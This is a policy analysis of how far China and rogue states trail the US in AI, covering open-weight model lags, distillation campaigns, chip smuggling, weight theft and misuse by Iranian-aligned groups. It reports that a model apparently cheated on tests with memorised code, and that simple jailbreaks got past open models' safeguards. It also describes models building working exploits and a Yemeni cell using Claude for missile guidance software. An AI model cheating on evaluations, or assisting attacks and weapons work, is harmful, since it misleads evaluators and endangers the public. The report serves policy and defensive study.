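The race is with China, and most of the danger comes from how close it is. Katzke and Futerman think only states with AI companies, large data centres and chip factories could build superintelligence, which excludes North Korea and Iran. They also think the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Even if American companies took twice as long to develop their next few models, North Korea still could not train one.

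A slower pace could even help against a state that relies on copying. Suppose the first model able to design a dangerous virus would appear in 12 months at full speed or 24 months at half speed, and North Korea would obtain an equivalent a year later in either case. At half speed, North Korea would have the capability in month 36 instead of month 24. Health agencies could use the extra year to build up disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment.

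Slowing down would work only if China slowed down too. If the United States slowed alone, a Chinese developer might reach a dangerous level of capability first and publish its model, and defenders would have nothing better to use against it. To stay safe from rogue states, leading states therefore need to stay far enough ahead of whichever developer publishes the strongest models that they have time to repair their own weaknesses first. That is a much smaller goal than military dominance over China.

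How much the United States could safely slow down depends partly on China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want Washington to avoid provoking it. There is some evidence against this conclusion. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. A leader only a few months ahead could not ignore such a plan for long, even though one company's plan does not amount to a national race.

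## How long the lead is, and over whom

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones. Nearly all of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so researchers often use one comparison to measure both the gap between American and Chinese models and the gap between closed and open-weight models. The lead over North Korea and Iran has to be measured separately, because neither country can train a model this advanced and both have to wait for one they can copy.

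### The lead over China

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding the first earlier rival that scored as well and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several hard tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60. A lag measured this way therefore doesn't show how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

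Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that these models lagged the frontier by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, measured on its own index of general capability. It also put the May gap at 8 points on that index. Epoch AI says the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points would normally represent almost seven months of progress. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be right because the frontier advances in jumps. Just after a jump, a follower may still match a fairly recent model while trailing far behind the newest.

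The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately and found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Its earlier tests, of models released between January and September 2025, had shown a lag of six to ten months.

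The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model that month. CAISI combines results from many tests using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

Estimates from the autumn are at the upper end of this range. In October Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reported that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models did about as well as American ones had six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* raised the possibility of a nine-month gap. It started from a September estimate of three to six months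 by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and argued that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could slow Chinese developers further. The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast, and the article does not explain how it was reached.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
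| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Autumn 2026 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 6.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | Chinese and Western models, forecast | Up to 9 months |

These estimates come from different tests, so they don't yet show that the gap is widening. The best sign that it is widening comes from the Artificial Analysis index, on which the leader was 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2 in June. By the time of the Tom's Hardware article, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points, 18 more than the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added.

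### Why the real gap may be different

Some tests are too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of its hacking ability, scored 93 per cent. On a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent. The private test is probably the better guide, because the answers to a public test may have been in a model's training data.

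Memorised answers can inflate hacking scores too. In one test by Irregular, an AI security company, memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the company examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

A model with a respectable average score can also lack a particular skill. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on the code that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, scored 32 per cent on it. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi did not manage the most dangerous step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best American models managed it in 20. A possible explanation, given in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier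 US models by a wide margin*, is that Moonshot may have trained Kimi largely on answers from Claude, which Anthropic stops from answering advanced questions about attacks.

Other features of the tests make the gap look too large. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. For a hacker choosing between renting an American model and downloading a Chinese one, the gap in usefulness is therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

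Nobody outside the AI companies knows what models they have not released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Chinese developers might well have very good unreleased models. American companies also use models internally before selling them, so it is unclear whether comparing released models overstates or understates the American lead. A secret Chinese model would shorten the American lead over China, but it would not help North Korea unless someone shared or stole it.

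### What North Korea and Iran could train

Neither government publishes a count of its AI chips, but a rough calculation shows how far each is from training a frontier model. Suppose a large training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations, and a state has 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a powerful data-centre chip from 2022. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that. The run would take about 40 years, or about five months with 100,000 chips.

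North Korea has far fewer than 100,000 such chips, as far as outsiders know. Kim writes that it reportedly uses older server chips, consumer graphics cards and mobile processors for specific military tasks, such as analysing reconnaissance images. Electricity is a smaller obstacle than chips. South Korean estimates put the North's total generation at about 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 3 gigawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need perhaps 150 megawatts, or about 5 per cent of that. A dictatorship could divert that much power, though everyone else would suffer badly. Buying 100,000 restricted chips without anyone noticing would be difficult.

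North Korea has talented people. Its team came fourth in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2019, and its hackers are among the most successful in the world. But they have had no chance to practise managing huge training runs in their own country.

Iran has more resources, including a much larger power grid and several strong technical universities, although many of their graduates emigrate and electricity shortages have caused repeated blackouts in recent years. It also lacks the factories to make advanced chips, and American sanctions bar it from buying such chips. Iranian developers have responded by adapting foreign models. In 2024, the Iranian company Part AI released Dorna, a Persian-language model adapted from one of the smaller Llama 3 models, whose weights the American company Meta had published.

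### The lag of a state that has to copy

Dorna illustrates what determines the lag of a country that cannot build a frontier model. Its engineers have to wait until they can get a suitable model, and then they need time to put it to work:

lag = time until an obtainable equivalent exists + time to field it

For a state that relies on published models, the first term is the open-weight lag, which is the time published models take to match the leading ones. If its spies steal a leading model's weights sooner, the term is the time until the theft. Renting access to a leading model can reduce the lag to almost nothing for any task the seller fails to block.

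The second term covers finding hardware, removing safeguards, and connecting the model to the tools its users need. Removing safeguards takes little time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Finding hardware could take months the first time and almost no time after that. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a state that already had a server for GLM-5.2 could probably run GLM-5.3 as soon as it downloaded it.

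Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months, and assuming two months for fielding, gives these dates:

| | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| A developer publishes an equivalent | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| A rogue state has it working | October 2026 | January 2027 |

The total is six to nine months from the public announcement, although Anthropic must have had the model somewhat earlier. AISI warned that its July results were not enough to predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, so the illustration needs checking against what happened next.

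### Whether an open model has caught up with Mythos Preview

Kimi K3 came close to Mythos Preview but did not match it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a network. UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Kimi K3 took it over in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, according to UK AISI and CAISI. With only ten attempts each, the difference between one success and three could be chance, so the gap in average steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was weaker. Because the simulated network had no defenders, neither result shows that a model could take over a well-guarded company's network.

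GLM-5.3 has a stronger claim. Z.ai launched it on 14 August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later (CNA, *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*). In Anthropic's own comparison on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Fasano and colleagues concluded that models of this kind "have now arrived" in the hands of anyone who wants them.

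Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Z.ai's own figures support the same conclusion. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, though the two may have run the test differently. Z.ai also admitted that GLM-5.3 was well behind Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5, which scored 78 per cent.

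Broader measures are less favourable to GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's estimate implies a lag of six to seven months at release, which puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of the 13 attack scenarios in Irregular's tests. The evidence that it matches Mythos Preview is therefore good for attacks on browsers but much weaker for long attacks on whole networks.

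The illustration fits browser attacks well. Z.ai launched its model about four months after Anthropic's announcement, with the weights due before the five-month mark. A state that took another two months to field the model would have had it working by about the end of October.

### The hardware to run a copy

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*. CAISI ran a version that stores each parameter in one byte, so it takes up about 744 gigabytes of memory. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the model and the text it is working on, and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says GLM-5.3 has a base of about the same size, so its needs should be similar.

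Older hardware would also work if engineers compressed each parameter to half a byte, which would lose some quality but reduce the model to about 372 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, can hold 640 gigabytes. The older server chips that Kim mentions might therefore be enough, if North Korea has eight good ones in the same place. Consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each could also hold the compressed model, but North Korea would need at least 16 of them, and they would exchange data slowly.

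One server can do useful work. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, for one attempt at its simulated network. At an assumed 2,000 tokens a second, a server would process that many in about 14 hours, so North Korea could make one or two attempts a day with it. The five million AI chips that Pruet and colleagues attribute to the United States would fill more than 600,000 servers of the same size.

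Smaller models need even less hardware. In another Anthropic test that Kumari describes, researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about two flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, which cost $20.40.

Sanctions make all this harder without ruling it out. The UN Security Council banned the sale of almost all machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea in 2017, and American export rules cover both countries. These measures are well suited to stopping a shipment of 100,000 chips, but the hardware needed to run a model fits in a single crate, which customs officers would have to catch. 80,000 Hours describes one smuggling network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of AI chips towards China, enough for about 400 servers at $400,000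 each. A state could also import nothing and rent computing power abroad under a false name. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at advertised prices.

### What could change the lead

The lead over rogue states would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. Alibaba has already released its large Qwen 4 model only as a paid service, according to Tom's Hardware. Other companies have a financial reason to do the same. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that it is hard to make money from models anyone can download for free. If they all closed their models, North Korea would have to wait longer for advanced AI, though the American lead over China would not change.

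Tighter chip rules could lengthen both leads by slowing the developers whose models others copy. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Chinese chips are a poor substitute so far, as Huawei's next one will do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's newest. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, and that copying American models is most of the reason why the actual gap is smaller. Blocking the copying could therefore roughly double the present lead, but only if American companies could stop almost all of it.

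Several developments could shorten the lead. A developer outside China could publish a stronger model than any Chinese company has, and export controls on China would not affect it. Engineers also keep fitting more ability into less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Software that combines several available models may also shorten the lead. The Japanese company Sakana AI told customers that its Fugu Ultra system could reach the level of Mythos by switching between other companies' models. Axios reported this claim without independent test results. The greatest uncertainty is theft, which could remove the open-weight lag altogether.

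## How capability reaches states that cannot build it

North Korea and Iran can get advanced AI through six channels. They can download published weights, sign up to use a model under a false name, train their own model on its answers, obtain restricted chips, steal weights, or receive technology from an ally. Chinese developers use most of these channels too, but mainly to train their own models. North Korea and Iran mainly need a working copy of someone else's model, so a barrier that holds China back may hardly affect them.

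### Published weights

An engineer in Tehran can run a published model on local machines without an internet connection. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* calls this a blind spot. Anthropic discovered Iranian misuse of Claude because it monitors its own customers, but no company can monitor a model running on someone else's computer. This makes the most accessible channel the hardest to measure, and nobody outside these governments knows how much they use it.

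Like GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's R1-0528 is a published model with weak safeguards. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

Only the developer can close this channel, and only before publishing the model's weights. Congress has more control over which models Americans run. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced in October 2026, that would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal devices. The bill might protect government networks, but it would not stop anyone in Iran from downloading the models.

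### Distillation

Distillation works especially well when the stronger model's answers include its step-by-step reasoning, because the second model can then learn the method as well as the result. Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that American companies object when competitors distil their models covertly, which breaks the companies' terms of service. The most detailed evidence of covert distillation at that time was Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

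Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger figures. The company attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
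| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The figures add up to about 190 million, but they cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's, although its total was much smaller.

According to the American firm Anthropic, Chinese companies have used its model, Claude, to improve their own. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model. Moonshot secretly passed some customers' questions to Claude, presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi, and kept some of the exchanges for training. One of those customers, whom Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek did something similar and exposed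 live passwords for a Russian government database to Anthropic.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, reports at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP took its figures from Anthropic's disclosures in February and June, so this total and the earlier one both depend on Anthropic's account of its competitors. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the figures.

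Other evidence confirms the practice, though not Anthropic's numbers. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. In September, US agencies called distillation "the core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* also cites papers on military and police applications.

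It is harder to say how much China gains from distillation. The Straits Times notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for computing power. SCSP accepts that test scores cannot distinguish copying from good Chinese engineering. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, still thinks copying very probably explains much of China's progress, because Chinese companies lack the chips for expensive trial and error. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent only $600 on distillation. But the researchers started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained, so the project does not show that anyone can make a frontier model for $600.

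North Korea could use the same method to add a narrow skill to a model it had downloaded, but it gains more from the distillation that Chinese developers do before they publish their models. Anthropic says Z.ai targeted the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3, the open model that came close to Mythos Preview at attacking browsers. If Anthropic is right, some of that skill passed from an American company to a Chinese one and then to anyone with a suitable server. Distillation does not copy the original model's safeguards, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that it can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about either subject.

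#### What Washington and the companies have done

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned in a memo on distillation that copiers could deliberately strip out security protections, ASIS International reports. He also promised help for companies defending themselves and action against the foreign firms responsible, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. That month a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish such firms. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

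Anthropic uses several defences against distillation. It tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation, because banning them individually achieves little. Its software blocks requests that match patterns typical of distillation. Claude also summarises its reasoning, which makes the stolen text less useful for training, and Anthropic can demand proof of identity from customers it suspects.

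Anthropic reports that these measures led Z.ai to give up trying to copy hacking skills from Fable, Claude's best publicly available version. It says the company turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker. One developer's good security can therefore shift the copying to a competitor's models. A common minimum standard would help more, but every American company would have to adopt it.

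Keeping a model off the market offers stronger protection. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not sell to the general public. Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive access to important new models for a period and compensating their developers for lost sales. This would prolong the military's advantage, but hospitals and power companies would also need access during that period to repair their systems before attackers had a copy.

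### False names and stolen keys

Using a model through a commercial service takes almost no hardware, because the model runs on the seller's computers. Companies such as Anthropic block customers in Iran and China, but middlemen known as "transfer stations" resell access. They open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or they use stolen keys, which are the codes that let a customer's software connect to a model. They charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*.

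Chinese AI companies are the largest known users of this market, but smaller customers can use it too. North Korean technology workers used commercial AI services under disguised identities in 2025. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects. Most involved ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses. In a separate criminal case, attackers stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

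Resellers adapt quickly to identity checks, the obvious remedy. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts connected with Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second. Some accounts in that second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so closing a single reseller can affect several customers.

A seller can learn what an adversary is working on by monitoring its account, but cannot take back what the adversary has already learned or built by closing it. The Washington Institute describes an engineering group in Houthi-held Yemen that used Claude to build simulation tools it could keep running offline.

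### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

A restricted buyer in China can get access to chips in two main ways. A company in a third country can buy the chips and secretly send them on, or it can keep them in its own data centre and sell the buyer computing time. The second method may be legal, because export controls traditionally cover goods that cross a border, and the chips never reach China.

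In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, in the largest publicly known diversion case. They allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants arranged for many of them to go to China, leaving dummy servers behind to fool inspectors. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. At $400,000 per server, $2.5 billion would buy about 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips. A Chinese developer could use a large share of them for training, while North Korea would need only one server to run a copied model.

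Licensed sales could far exceed smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, more than 17 times the 50,000 chips in the smuggling example. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the main chip model.

#### The new rule on remote access

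The US government has acted against rented computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had been providing Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspected it of also diverting chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November and put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist a week later.

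Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Data centres must check who ultimately owns their customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil generally need separate licences because the department considers diversion from those countries unusually likely.

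The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The large training run in the previous section's example would take more than 50 years on that many chips, so the limit makes sense for blocking frontier training. Running GLM-5.2, however, takes only eight newer chips. North Korea and Iran are among the listed countries, but a North Korean front company could rent eight such chips and use only about 1 or 2 per cent of the limit.

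The rule's legal basis may also be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously said export rules did not cover the sale of computing time. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed that bill in January, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

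By early December, the annual defence package looked like a more promising route. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the package, which Congress had yet to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict remote access and block sales of advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making machines. All three could make training harder for Chinese companies. Tracking might also catch a server being diverted to North Korea, though it would not affect older chips already there.

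### Stealing the weights

A rogue state could steal the leader's model instead of waiting for a Chinese equivalent. It might hack the computers that store the model's weights, hack a supplier with access, or recruit an employee. It would then need to copy a very large file without anyone noticing.

Slowing outgoing data is therefore a useful defence. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy a 744-gigabyte model in about 17 hours. If the company limited that connection to 1 megabit a second, the copy would take 69 days, giving security staff much longer to spot it. The limit has to cover every way out of the secure network, including storage drives an insider could carry away.

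RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and proposed five levels of security. Each level should stop attackers with roughly the resources shown here.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Skilled opportunist | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
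| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, $10 million and a year |
| 5 | Top state agency on a highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years |

RAND did not publish a score for each company. It judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited that judgement when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic's earlier standard, which it began applying to some models in May 2025, was meant to stop most attackers outside government but not state programmes aimed specifically at the company. That suggests protection below level 4, though outsiders cannot check how well it works.

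Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in 2025, recommends security level 2 for models that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models able to automate AI research. This order makes sense if the main worry is a rival racing towards superintelligence, but looks much less sensible if it is a rogue state with a laboratory, because level 2 is not expected to stop a professional team of government hackers.

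North Korea probably belongs between levels 3 and 4. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. They can clearly mount long operations, but that theft does not prove they could steal a frontier model from a guarded data centre.

The public record in 2026 contains no confirmed state theft of a leading company's unpublished weights, and no outside audit that puts any leading developer at level 4 or 5. It does include smaller failures. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its first Llama model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems. They could use the model, but there are no reports that they obtained its weights.

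Both cases involved people or companies that already had some authorised access. Sharing a model with more defenders, such as power companies and hospitals, would give the developer more accounts and contractors to protect, and so would carry some risk of theft.

### How American hacking tools armed North Korea

No known theft of AI weights has yet caused a disaster, but the loss of American hacking tools is a close precedent. The National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It let an intruder run code on another machine over a network without the owner clicking on anything. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and other NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who its members were or how they got the tools.

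Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA had warned it. The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix and 28 days after the leak, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers. It encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them.

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, according to the National Audit Office. The Department of Health later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. The attackers collected about $140,000 in ransom, while estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

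A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed the outbreak on its first day. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address before spreading. He registered it, which made most new copies stop. The US government publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017 and announced charges against a North Korean programmer the following year. North Korea denied responsibility.

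The United States was ahead of North Korea in finding and exploiting this flaw, yet North Korea used the leaked attack to cause worldwide damage. It did not need to match the NSA's research, because the leak gave it a working tool and slow repairs left it plenty of targets. A leading state that uses AI to build up a stock of secret attacks would create the same danger, and its stock might be larger. Reporting a flaw to the software's maker reduces the danger, because a stolen attack becomes less useful as owners install the fix, but the state also gives up a way into an enemy's systems.

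The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group other researchers had linked to China was using versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the leak made them public. Symantec suggested that the group might have reconstructed the tools from attacks it had observed. If so, a capable rival can acquire a tool without stealing it once the owner has used it.

### Technology from an ally

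An ally can supply finished equipment and people who know how to use it, neither of which comes with a downloaded file. Iran first supplied Shahed attack drones and production technology for Russia's war in Ukraine, and Russia then built the drones in large numbers and improved them. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Russia was sending improved drone components to Iran. Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, said in June 2025 that Russia had agreed to help North Korea begin making Shahed-type drones.

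Ukraine has an interest in publicising these links, and neither report shows that Russia has transferred an advanced general-purpose AI model. But drone technology may include navigation or target-recognition software already tested in combat. Ukrainian officials have found small Nvidia computers in some Russian drones. A state that received such a system would not have to train the model, write the surrounding software or learn from its own failures.

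American companies cannot close this channel by screening customers, and export controls can affect only the parts that Russia still buys abroad. Washington could pressure Russia to stop or offer it something in return. Intercepting shipments might delay hardware but would do little to stop engineers from travelling or sending designs.

### Which channels matter most

The evidence supports ranking the channels differently for rogue states and China. The rankings are judgements based on how likely each channel is to work and how much capability it could provide.

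| Channel | Importance for a rogue state | Importance for China |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 1 | 5 |
| False accounts and stolen keys | 2 | 4 |
| Transfer from an ally | 3 | 6 |
| Theft of weights | 4 | 3 |
| Smuggled or rented chips | 5 | 1 |
| Distillation | 6 | 2 |

Published weights rank first for a rogue state because they are available now and the developer cannot withdraw them. Accounts give access to better models, but only until the seller notices and blocks the user. Theft would rank first if it gave North Korea a dangerous unpublished model, but it ranks lower because no such theft is publicly known. Chips rank fifth only because a rogue state can do a lot with a small number of them.

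China depends far more on chips, because even a company with excellent stolen or distilled answers needs computing power to train its next model. Distillation ranks second because it can shorten that training. China uses false accounts mostly for distillation, so ranking them separately understates their value. Theft would matter more to China if AI research began to accelerate sharply, because a Chinese developer could use the stolen system to improve its own.

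The November rule on rented computing is therefore mainly a policy against China. Stronger controls on distillation also target Chinese developers, but they would slow rogue states indirectly if those developers then published weaker models. Checking small customers more carefully would do more against North Korea and Iran, as would raising security from level 2 to level 4 for models useful in making weapons. Level 4 should also stop many Chinese operations, though probably not the most determined.

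Persuading Chinese companies to keep dangerous models private would close the most important channel through which AI capability reaches North Korea and Iran. But American officials who judged policies only by the size of the US lead over China would see no benefit in it.

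## What rogue states do with AI that is not the best

Iranian security agencies, a weapons cell in Yemen and North Korean thieves have all used AI without having the strongest models. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Except in one distillation case, the people involved used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos. Their activities provide some of the best public evidence on whether being behind in AI keeps a hostile state from doing harm.

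### A weapons cell in Yemen

The cell worked in northern Yemen, in territory held by the Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran. It had three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Its members already had hardware and some expertise, and they used Claude in place of software engineers. They ran several copies at once. One wrote guidance software, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code.

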